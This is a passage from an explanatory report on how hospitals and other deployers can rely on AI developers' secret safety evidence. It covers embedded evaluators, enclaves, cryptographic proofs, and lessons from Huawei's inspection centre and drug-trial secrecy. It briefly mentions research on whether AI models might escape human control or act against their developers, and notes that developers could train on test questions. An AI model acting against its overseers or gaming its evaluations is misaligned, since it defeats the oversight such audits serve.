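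They would also give the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every quarter that state whether any redaction affects the conclusions, and a published response from the developer. None of these proposals would bind a developer that preferred other terms, although buyers could ask for an assurance level in their contracts.

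### Relying on a conclusion without its evidence

People often rely on conclusions of this kind, as investors do when they trust a company's audited accounts without seeing the ledgers. Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as a model, but accounting has settled rules, so two competent auditors who see the same books should usually agree. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of whether AI systems might escape human control has no such rules. Developers don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. If the evidence also stays secret, other researchers can't use it to develop better methods.

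METR's November report supports Cotra's argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second evaluator might well have reached a different figure from the same evidence.

How much an endorsement is worth depends on how often the evaluator would have endorsed a false claim. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's safety claim is false, and that the evaluator endorses 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. (All these numbers are invented.) After an endorsement, the chance that the claim is false is

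0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95),

or about 3.4%. If poor access or weak methods lead the evaluator to endorse 80% of false claims, the chance is 8.6%, and the hospital has learned almost nothing.

The hospital can estimate that error rate to some extent without the secret evidence, but it needs to know what the evaluator could examine, what the developer refused and which tests would have exposed a false claim. Apollo's right to explain its limits is therefore valuable even if OpenAI redacts much of the evidence.

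A secret veto does more damage than a redaction. A developer could quietly hire three evaluators like the first one, block any unfavourable report and publish one endorsement. If the evaluators err independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will endorse a false claim. The chance that a claim is false despite the published endorsement is then 6.8%, twice as high as before. Public notice at the start of every assessment would let readers count the missing reports.

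METR's record gives some reassurance that it is willing to criticise developers. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

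In all four of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. These reviews can't show what would happen if METR found a high risk shortly before an expensive release, when Anthropic would have much stronger reasons to redact the evidence or end the arrangement.

The August report also shows how an evaluator can help even when the public can't see the original. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the estimate,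 but readers could easily have inferred a much lower figure. Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected that impression without seeing the private version.

A deployer can reasonably give more weight to an evaluator's narrow findings than to its broad ones. Confirming that a redacted passage contains what its label claims, or that the developer ran a certain test, takes little judgement. An overall verdict of "low risk" takes much more, so the hospital should look for a second evaluator or for public evidence that supports the verdict.

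The hospital should also check that the evaluation covers the risk it is worried about. METR, Redwood and Apollo have mostly studied whether models might act against their developers or cause a catastrophe, and a model could pass those tests and still confuse two drugs in a discharge letter. Faculty's work at Anthropic, which includes testing safeguards with business users in mind, may be closer to what a hospital needs.

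An embedded evaluator could also check the developer's disclosures to deployers while revealing little of its secret information. If a hospital receives a list of known failures under an NDA, an evaluator already inside the company could compare the list with the full test records and tell the hospital whether it is complete. The test questions, transcripts and training methods would stay inside the company.

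## Inspection rooms, secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

An embedded evaluator can open files and question staff, so the developer has to trust that person a great deal. A clean room requires less trust because the inspector examines secret material in a controlled place, physical or digital, and may take out only agreed results. Courts and governments have inspected software in physical clean rooms for years, and their experience is a good guide to what can go wrong in the digital ones that researchers are building for AI models.

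### Source code under a protective order

When a court has to let one side examine the other's trade secret, the judge can issue a protective order, which names who may see the secret, limits what they may do with it and sets penalties for a breach. The two sides usually argue about the conditions.

In 2017 prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting. Some of the DNA on a revolver and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so they sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked the DNA to Pickett. His lawyers asked for the program's source code to check whether it worked as the company claimed.

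*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the New Jersey Appellate Division, describes the code inspection that Cybergenetics offered. An expert could read the code under supervision, on a computer the company provided, and take only handwritten notes. Any mishandling, even if careless, would carry an automatic liability of $1 million. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He was arguing that the defence didn't need the code, but the judges took his estimate as evidence that reading it was no real inspection. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, also objected that he couldn't run the code or email specialists in other fields about it.

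The judges ordered disclosure under a protective order and left the details to the trial court. They had found no other order with terms as rigid as the company's. A federal court in California that hears some of the most valuable American patent cases has a model order that sets no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code. The judges also thought the defence's proposal reasonable. It would let the expert work on a stand-alone computer, with whatever software the review needed, and copy short extracts into a report. It would bar anyone with a stake in competing software from taking part.

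The judges did not think testing the program's output was enough. TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if an unrelated person did. There is no true value to check this ratio against, whereas a breathalyser reading can be checked with a blood test. Perlin had also written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of the program. Source code reviews had found serious errors in a breathalyser and in New York City's own DNA program. The judges made a similar point about a competing product, STRmix, though STRmix (2021) replied that some statements about it in the supporting briefs were incorrect.

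A hospital can compare sepsis alerts with what happened to its patients, so it needs the code less than Pickett did. But it lacks his constitutional right to a fair trial, so it would have to negotiate for an inspection. Pickett's case suggests negotiating over whether the inspector can run the program, whom they can consult, and what penalty they would face for an honest mistake.

European data protection law also gives individuals a way to challenge trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection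 authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't replace this case-by-case weighing with a rule that always favours secrecy.

This right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision affects, so a hospital can't use it to question a developer. But a hospital that lets a model make such decisions may owe its patients that explanation. Its NDA should therefore let the hospital show the developer's information to a court or authority.

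### The Huawei centre

Telecoms operators such as BT and Vodafone are deployers of a kind, because they run their networks on other companies' equipment and software. Some of that equipment came from the Chinese company Huawei, and the British government feared it put the networks at risk. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the government. Inspectors there examined Huawei's source code, tested its products and reported the flaws they found to the operators.

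Huawei paid for its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and employed the staff. In 2013 a parliamentary committee called this a "self-policing arrangement", according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The Independent reported that the committee wanted an urgent review and wanted the centre to have staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The UK Government published the review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, in December 2013. Huawei kept ownership of the centre, but an oversight board began work in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy.

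The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes the safeguards. GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff, and all permanent staff needed the security clearance that the intelligence services require. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, approved the programme of work. Huawei and the centre agreed a budget each year. The government paid Ernst & Young to audit whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2018 the auditors found no major problem, although Huawei sometimes missed its deadlines for delivering code and equipment.

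The centre's findings are better evidence of its independence than the audit is. In 2018 the centre, with 38 staff, evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. In the software for a 4G base station it found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common component for encrypting connections, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006. In places Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, so anyone reading the code would see the safe name while the product used the unsafe function. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had planted the defects.

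The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board regarded this as a budget for activities Huawei had yet to specify. Inspection had not made the products much better, and the NCSC thought even limited assurance was possible only because the centre had found so many of the defects that people in Britain understood them fairly well.

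The centre also couldn't show that the code it had inspected was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre therefore had to compile the source code itself and check that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had supplied, but Huawei's process for building its software was too disorderly for this. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source. Of the four products Huawei supplied for a trial, the centre managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no operator could install that version because it didn't fit the rest of their systems.

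By 2020 Huawei had met the NCSC's requirement for eight product builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei had also fixed the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year, but the board saw no overall improvement in its software quality. The board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. If a company can influence that choice, it can steer inspectors away from its worst products.

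The arrangement came to depend on politics. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in 2020, the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced legal orders requiring 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027. The board published its full analysis in 2019, without a secret annex, but City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had come out since 2021. The government has since ended the board's work, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

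### The model tested and the model served

A hospital may read an evaluation of one AI model but send its questions to a server that runs another. The developer might have retrained the model or rounded its weights to save money, a technique called quantisation.

Weights are easier to match than Huawei's software, because nobody has to compile them. If the evaluator and the server use the same file, the hashes will match. But a model's answers also depend on its standing instructions, its filters and the program that runs it, so a matching hash for the weights alone isn't enough to show that the two systems are the same. If only the developer can see the server, the hospital has to take the developer's word for the hash, so it needs confirmation from a source the developer can't alter.

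The processor keeps a secure enclave's memory encrypted, so the machine's operator can't read it. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program running inside the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that the person verifying the statement checks that the manufacturer's signature is valid and that the program's hash matches an approved version. The statement must also include a new number that the verifier has just sent, which shows that the statement isn't a copy of an old one.

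### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a prototype of an audit that works this way:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the tests and the program that will score them.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The hardware signs a statement that covers the program and the public key.
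3. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. The developer then sends its weights and the auditor sends its tests, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave calculates hashes of the weights and the tests. It runs the tests in a sealed-off area, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the rest.
5. Only one overall result comes out. A signed statement ties it to the hashes of the model and the tests, and the enclave posts the statement to a public log.
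6. When the model goes into service, it runs in an enclave that compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each user can get a signed record that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The last step addresses the problem the Huawei centre struggled with for years. A hospital could keep the signed record with each discharge letter and later prove which model wrote the letter.

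The design also keeps the tests secret from the developer. In a 2025 paper, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that effective outside evaluation of proprietary AI needs this mutual privacy. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident. An auditor that sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service reveals them on first use. Some test material is also sensitive, such as a hospital's real discharge letters or questions about weapons. With an enclave, the hospital could test a model on its letters without showing them to the developer, if privacy law allowed that use.

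### Cost and speed

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic prompts. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which at the time used ordinary processors and not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run large models. To fit the model into memory, they quantised it, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16.

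| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on the general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the ordinary processor, not with the enclave.)

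A hospital would need to run 30,000 letters to have a good chance of catching an error that occurs once in 10,000. At 400 tokens per letter, one enclave would take about 75 days and cost roughly $700, while the GPU would take under 17 hours and cost about $14. The hospital could rent 75 enclaves and finish in a day for the same $700, so the cost need not prevent the test.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Leading models have far more than 8 billion weights and run on many GPUs at once, but when Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, an enclave could not span several GPUs. They expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with GPUs that can work with enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100. Bicakci cites Microsoft's confidential AI service and a technical design from Anthropic as signs that enclaves are becoming practical for language models. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software,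 used enclaves for AI evaluation as early as 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues consider its system less general and harder to reproduce than theirs.

For models too large to fit in the enclave, they suggest having an enclave make a quantised copy and certify which model it came from. The auditor tests the copy while the developer serves the original, which partly brings back the problem the enclave was meant to solve. In their experiment, the quantised model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit version, though part of the gap came from a shorter limit on the text it could process. The certificate would prove where the copy came from, but a hospital would still not know whether the copy and the original confuse the same drugs.

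### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that its model got 430 of 500 test questions right, while keeping the weights secret.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on the tests and produces a cryptographic proof that its answers came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without using an enclave or trusting a chip manufacturer.

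Checking a computation can be much faster than repeating it. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, this takes about *n*² steps, while the standard way of multiplying them takes about *n*³. If the numbers come from a finite field with *p* elements, a false *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for AI models use related random checks and add masking so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

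Producing the proof takes the most computation. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a letter, 30,000 letters would take more than ten months on one machine. In April 2026 Bicakci still judged that such proofs required too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. They are more practical for spot checks, in which a hospital picks a few answers at random and asks the developer to prove that the audited model produced them.

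These proofs also protect only the developer. The developer has to run the model, so it sees the auditor's questions. The auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, which prevents the developer from adjusting the model to fit them. But the developer has then seen the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. Other cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but according to Bicakci they are several orders of magnitude away from practical use on large language models.

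### What a verified score leaves open

Researchers keep finding flaws in enclave hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and others interfere with the machine's memory. Physical access often makes these attacks easier, and a developer that hosts its own audit has it. Running the audit on a third party's machine would be safer. The signed statement also covers the machine's low-level software, so a hospital can reject results from a version with a known flaw.

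Running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, because an attacker would have to break every type. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, this also makes a leak more likely, since breaking one enclave is enough to reveal the weights or the tests. A developer could reasonably refuse to take that extra risk with its most valuable file for a routine check.

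An enclave runs only the tests the two sides agreed on. Suppose one of these tests finds that a model got 497 of 500 discharge letters right. The enclave would return only the score, 99.4%. The hospital would also want to know whether the three mistakes were spelling errors or wrong drugs, which a human inspector would check.

The limit on results can be looser than that without endangering the weights. A score from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most about nine bits of information. The weights in the prototype took up about 32 billion bits. The auditor could ask hundreds of follow-up questions with short numerical answers, such as the number of errors that involved a drug name, and still extract almost none of the information in the weights. Full transcripts would reveal more, but the developer and the auditor could agree in advance on a limit, such as the text of up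 to 20 failures.

An enclave could also measure the overlap between a developer's training data and an auditor's test questions, with each party loading its own files. None of the companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed such overlap. The enclave's signed statement would prove only that the program had run on the files it received. If the developer left out part of its training data, the signature would still be valid, but the reported overlap could be too low.

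Attestation doesn't show whether a test was a good one. Bicakci stresses that it can show that the right model processed the right input, but not that the model made a good decision. If Epic had evaluated its first sepsis model in an enclave, the hardware would have signed the company's own accuracy figures, but hospitals still wouldn't have known that Epic had used billing codes to identify cases of sepsis.

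Secret tests make this harder to notice, because the hospital can't read the questions either. It has to rely on the auditor and the regulator who approved them, or supply its own questions. The auditor can keep the questions secret and still publish what the test measured, how it defined a correct answer, how many questions it contained and whose patients they came from.

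## Confidential filing with medicines regulators and its record

In an enclave, a program checks material that the hospital never sees. At medicines regulators, officials do this checking. A supplier files its secret process with the regulator, and the supplier's customers rely on the regulator's assessment. This has worked well for deciding which medicines companies may sell, but much less well for telling doctors how good those medicines are.

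### How a drug master file works

Suppose a company makes tablets from an ingredient it buys. Before selling them in the United States, it must satisfy the medicines regulator, the FDA, about how the supplier makes that ingredient. The supplier may not want its customer to know, because the customer could take the process to a cheaper factory. It can use a drug master file, a confidential file that a supplier lodges with a medicines regulator so that its customers' applications can rely on it unseen. The rules are in section 314.420 of the federal drug regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, and FDA's *Drug Master Files* (2019), a draft guidance document, explains the procedure:

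1. The supplier sends the FDA a file on its process, factory and quality controls. The FDA checks the paperwork but doesn't approve the file, and it normally leaves the technical content unread for now.
2. The supplier writes a letter of authorisation, which lets a named customer rely on all or part of the file. The supplier can limit this permission to particular products.
3. The tablet maker puts a copy of the letter in its own application, and the FDA then reviews the technical content. Without such a letter the agency can't open the file at all, according to Johnson (2026), a supervisor there.
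4. The FDA decides whether the file supports this particular use. An ingredient that is pure enough for a tablet may not be pure enough for an injection.
5. If the FDA finds a fault, it writes to the supplier. Under the agency's 1989 guidance, FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files*, the tablet maker learns that the file is deficient and the general subject of the problem, but only the supplier gets the details.
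6. The FDA withholds approval until the supplier corrects the fault or the tablet maker finds another supplier.
7. A supplier that changes the file must notify every authorised customer in writing. It should also confirm each year that the file is current, and the FDA can close a file if it doesn't.

No law requires a supplier to use a master file. A packaging manufacturer can give the information directly to its customer. FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* presents the file as an option for a manufacturer that considers the information proprietary. The two companies can also share more than the procedure requires, so a customer with enough bargaining power can ask for the details under an NDA.

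Customers' ignorance of what is in a supplier's confidential file causes trouble. Pink Sheet's *The FDA's Best Tips For Avoiding Drug Master File Setbacks* reports that the FDA keeps finding "hidden facilities", which suppliers list in their files but are missing from the linked generic drug applications. A tablet maker may therefore not know every place that handles its ingredient.

### The same arrangement for an AI model

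In the discharge-letter program, the model's developer corresponds to the supplier and the software company that builds on the model to the tablet maker. In principle, the developer could file its test records and training methods with a regulator and give each software company a letter of authorisation. A software company with ten employees would then benefit from the same scrutiny of the developer as one with 10,000, which it could never get by negotiation.

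Part of this is already possible for AI in medical devices. FDA says applications for devices can generally refer to master files too, so a company that builds a diagnostic device on someone else's model could ask the developer to file the details with the agency. But many programs hospitals use, probably including one that only drafts letters, never go through this kind of review.

The review matters because problems in the supplier's confidential file can block a licence. If the file is vague, the FDA can keep asking questions, and the supplier can't sell to that customer for that product until it answers them. The customer also has a reason to press the supplier, even without knowing exactly what is wrong. American banks had no comparable power over the vendors who sent them incomplete documents about credit models.

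Under such a system, the hospital would learn that the regulator had passed the program, but not necessarily how often the program made mistakes or how many tests it had failed first. The regulation of medicines shows how much information can be lost this way.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Drug companies file clinical trial results and manufacturing details with the FDA. A company must register each trial it intends to use in an application, and its plan must state in advance how it will measure success. Later it submits the results and the raw data. The FDA can therefore see trials that failed and tell whether a company has changed its measure of success after seeing the results.

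*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The paper classed a trial as "questionable" if it missed its main target but met several lesser ones, or if it gave no clear answer for some other reason.

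| The FDA's view | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 positive results (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%). Journals presented 11 trials as positive, contrary to the FDA's view, although the planned main result of each was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

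The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo as the difference between the two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

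If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug does better than a randomly chosen patient on the placebo about 59% of the time with an effect of 0.31, and about 61% of the time with an effect of 0.41. Each of the 12 drugs worked better than a placebo when the researchers combined its trials, and the FDA's decisions to approve them were consistent with its own data. But a doctor weighing a drug against its side effects, or against talking therapy, needs to know the size of the benefit and can't learn that from the approval.

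Secrecy explains only part of this. The FDA released its reviews after approving the drugs, but for the eight older drugs the researchers had to use paper copies that colleagues had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Few doctors would have gone to that trouble. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

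A trial described as "not published" may still have appeared in a paper that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later study of the same 74 trials, found that 23 had no article of their own but appeared in such papers, and only nine were completely unpublished. The combined papers rarely gave each trial's result on the original question of whether the drug beat a placebo. One trial of the drug duloxetine contributed to 44 publications.

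Other treatments have the same problem. *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples of selective reporting from 40 conditions and about 50 treatments.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

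New rules probably helped. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that companies hadn't registered publicly in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and post basic results. The researchers can't separate the effect of these rules from that of lawsuits and bad publicity. The government has also been slow to enforce the law and, by the researchers' account, had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected.

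People still find disagreements between the FDA and the journals. In November 2026 the doctor Kevin Kennedy reported, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, that a leading psychiatry journal had published an antidepressant trial as positive although the FDA judged it negative. Kennedy described spending more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings about the drug.

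### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in the 2000s, and Britain spent £424 million on it. They did so partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications. An important source for that belief was a 2003 article that combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had been published in full in journals.

In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to Cochrane, a network of researchers that reviews medical evidence and had relied on the article. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche at first offered it only under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers didn't sign. They got parts of the trial reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2011, and Roche released the full reports in 2013 after a public campaign.

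The 2014 Cochrane review drew on 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. It found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and that people who took it had more nausea and vomiting. It found no reliable evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

The FDA had read far more of the evidence on Tamiflu than the buyers had. It had not allowed Roche to claim on the American label that Tamiflu prevented complications such as bacterial infections, while other public bodies said the drug did. Confidential review had kept an unproven claim off the label, but governments elsewhere relied on that claim when they bought the drug.

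Access to the full reports let researchers on both sides argue from the same trials, but it didn't settle every dispute. A 2015 analysis of Roche's trials, funded by a grant from the company, found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed influenza who took oseltamivir. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but it found no randomised trials that could be combined to measure the effect on severe outcomes. Observational studies of severely ill patients suggest that the drug reduces deaths, so the review still recommends keeping stockpiles.

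### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, sponsored Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents aged 12 to 18. A 2001 article by Martin Keller and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and effective for that age group. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on depressed children. GSK settled and agreed to post trial results online.

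*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's full report and part of the patients' original records. The 275 patients had taken a placebo, paroxetine or an older drug for eight weeks. On a 52-point depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant, and the trial's plan had treated four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

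The company's full report contained the same figures for the planned measures. Keller and colleagues had reported four other measures as significant, none of which was in the plan. The evidence on harm changed at each stage:

| | 2001 article | Company's full report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events with paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 | 7 | 11 |
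| The same with the placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the differences come from definitions. The article listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, and the reanalysis included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. The company's coding system also recorded most suicidal events as "emotional lability", which few readers would have understood to mean suicidal events. An AI developer could mislead a hospital in the same way by recording wrong drug names as "terminology variation".

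GSK let the researchers read about 77,000 pages of patients' records, but only through a remote desktop that served as a digital inspection room. It was so slow to use that in practice one person did the work, which limited how much the researchers could find. They examined the records of 93 patients and found 50 adverse events that the company had not copied into its report, 23 of them in patients on paroxetine. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

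The researchers weren't neutral, since two of them had worked for people suing drug companies, but they disclosed this and published their data so that others could check it. GSK told them that the 2001 article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and denied that it was false or misleading.

The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, and the article was the information they had about this one. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for this age group, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal did not attach a warning to the article until September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. A judge has since dismissed the suit, as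 Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports.

Unapproved uses of medicines illustrate a problem that a filing system for AI would also have. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a regulator could review only a few of them. For the rest, a deployer would have to rely on what the developer published.

### Europe publishes trial reports

The Tamiflu dispute helped persuade the EMA to publish trial reports itself. Under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the agency publishes the clinical reports in a company's application after deciding on the drug. The company removes details that could identify patients and proposes redactions for commercially confidential information, with a reason for each. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposed redaction. Anyone can read the reports on screen after registering, and researchers can download them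 for non-commercial use.

Someone who has read the full text therefore decides what stays secret. In the policy's first year, the EMA accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. It published 1.3 million pages, about 0.01% of which contained commercial redactions.

The policy covers clinical results but not the manufacturing process, which stays confidential. AI developers could similarly disclose test results and keep training methods confidential.

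The EMA has not applied the policy continuously. It stopped publishing new reports in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and resumed in stages from September 2023. A disclosure system needs staff, and the agency put other work first when it was short of them.

Companies challenged the EMA in court over a related practice, releasing documents on request. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a trial report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health to the release of toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both wanted the law to presume that such reports were confidential as a whole, although the EMA had already redacted some passages.

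The EU Court of Justice ruled against both companies in January 2020. One of its advisers, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended a presumption of confidentiality, but the judges held that the EMA did not have to apply one. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must explain specifically how its release would harm the company's commercial interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. xAI lost its first attempt to block California's training-data law for a similar lack of detail.

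### Patient data on request

Trial reports still leave out much of the data on individual patients, which companies can't simply publish because of privacy. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, which began in 2011, acts as an intermediary. A researcher sends Yale a proposal setting out the question and planned analysis. If Yale approves it, the researcher signs an agreement and analyses the data on a secure platform without taking a copy. Johnson & Johnson has given Yale the authority to decide who may use its trial data.

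YODA's first project examined Medtronic's bone-growth product for spinal surgery. Yale obtained the company's trial data and commissioned two independent teams to analyse it. In 2013 both teams reported that the product had no clinically important advantage over an ordinary bone graft in relieving pain. Both also found a possible increase in cancer, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

Researchers use such services less than their supporters hoped. By the end of 2015, they had requested only about 15% of the 3,255 trials available through YODA and two similar platforms, according to a count published in the medical journal JAMA. The services are still useful, because a single reanalysis can change what doctors prescribe, and a company may report more carefully if it knows that outsiders can check. But somebody has to pay for the analyses. Yale's first project succeeded partly because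 it commissioned them instead of waiting for volunteers. A hospital purchasing group that won access to a developer's test records would probably need to commission analyses too.

### Rejection letters and American secrecy law

The FDA kept its rejections secret for decades. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the agency generally cannot reveal that an application exists until it approves the drug, unless the application's existence is already public. When the agency rejected a drug, investors and doctors usually heard about it from the company.

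In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 letters rejecting drug applications with the applicants' press releases and found that the releases included only about 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old rejection letters for products it later approved. That September it added 89 newer ones, including some for products it had not approved, and promised to release future letters promptly. It still redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A rejection letter is especially useful to a buyer because it lists the faults an independent reader found, which may be all the buyer needs from a very long file.

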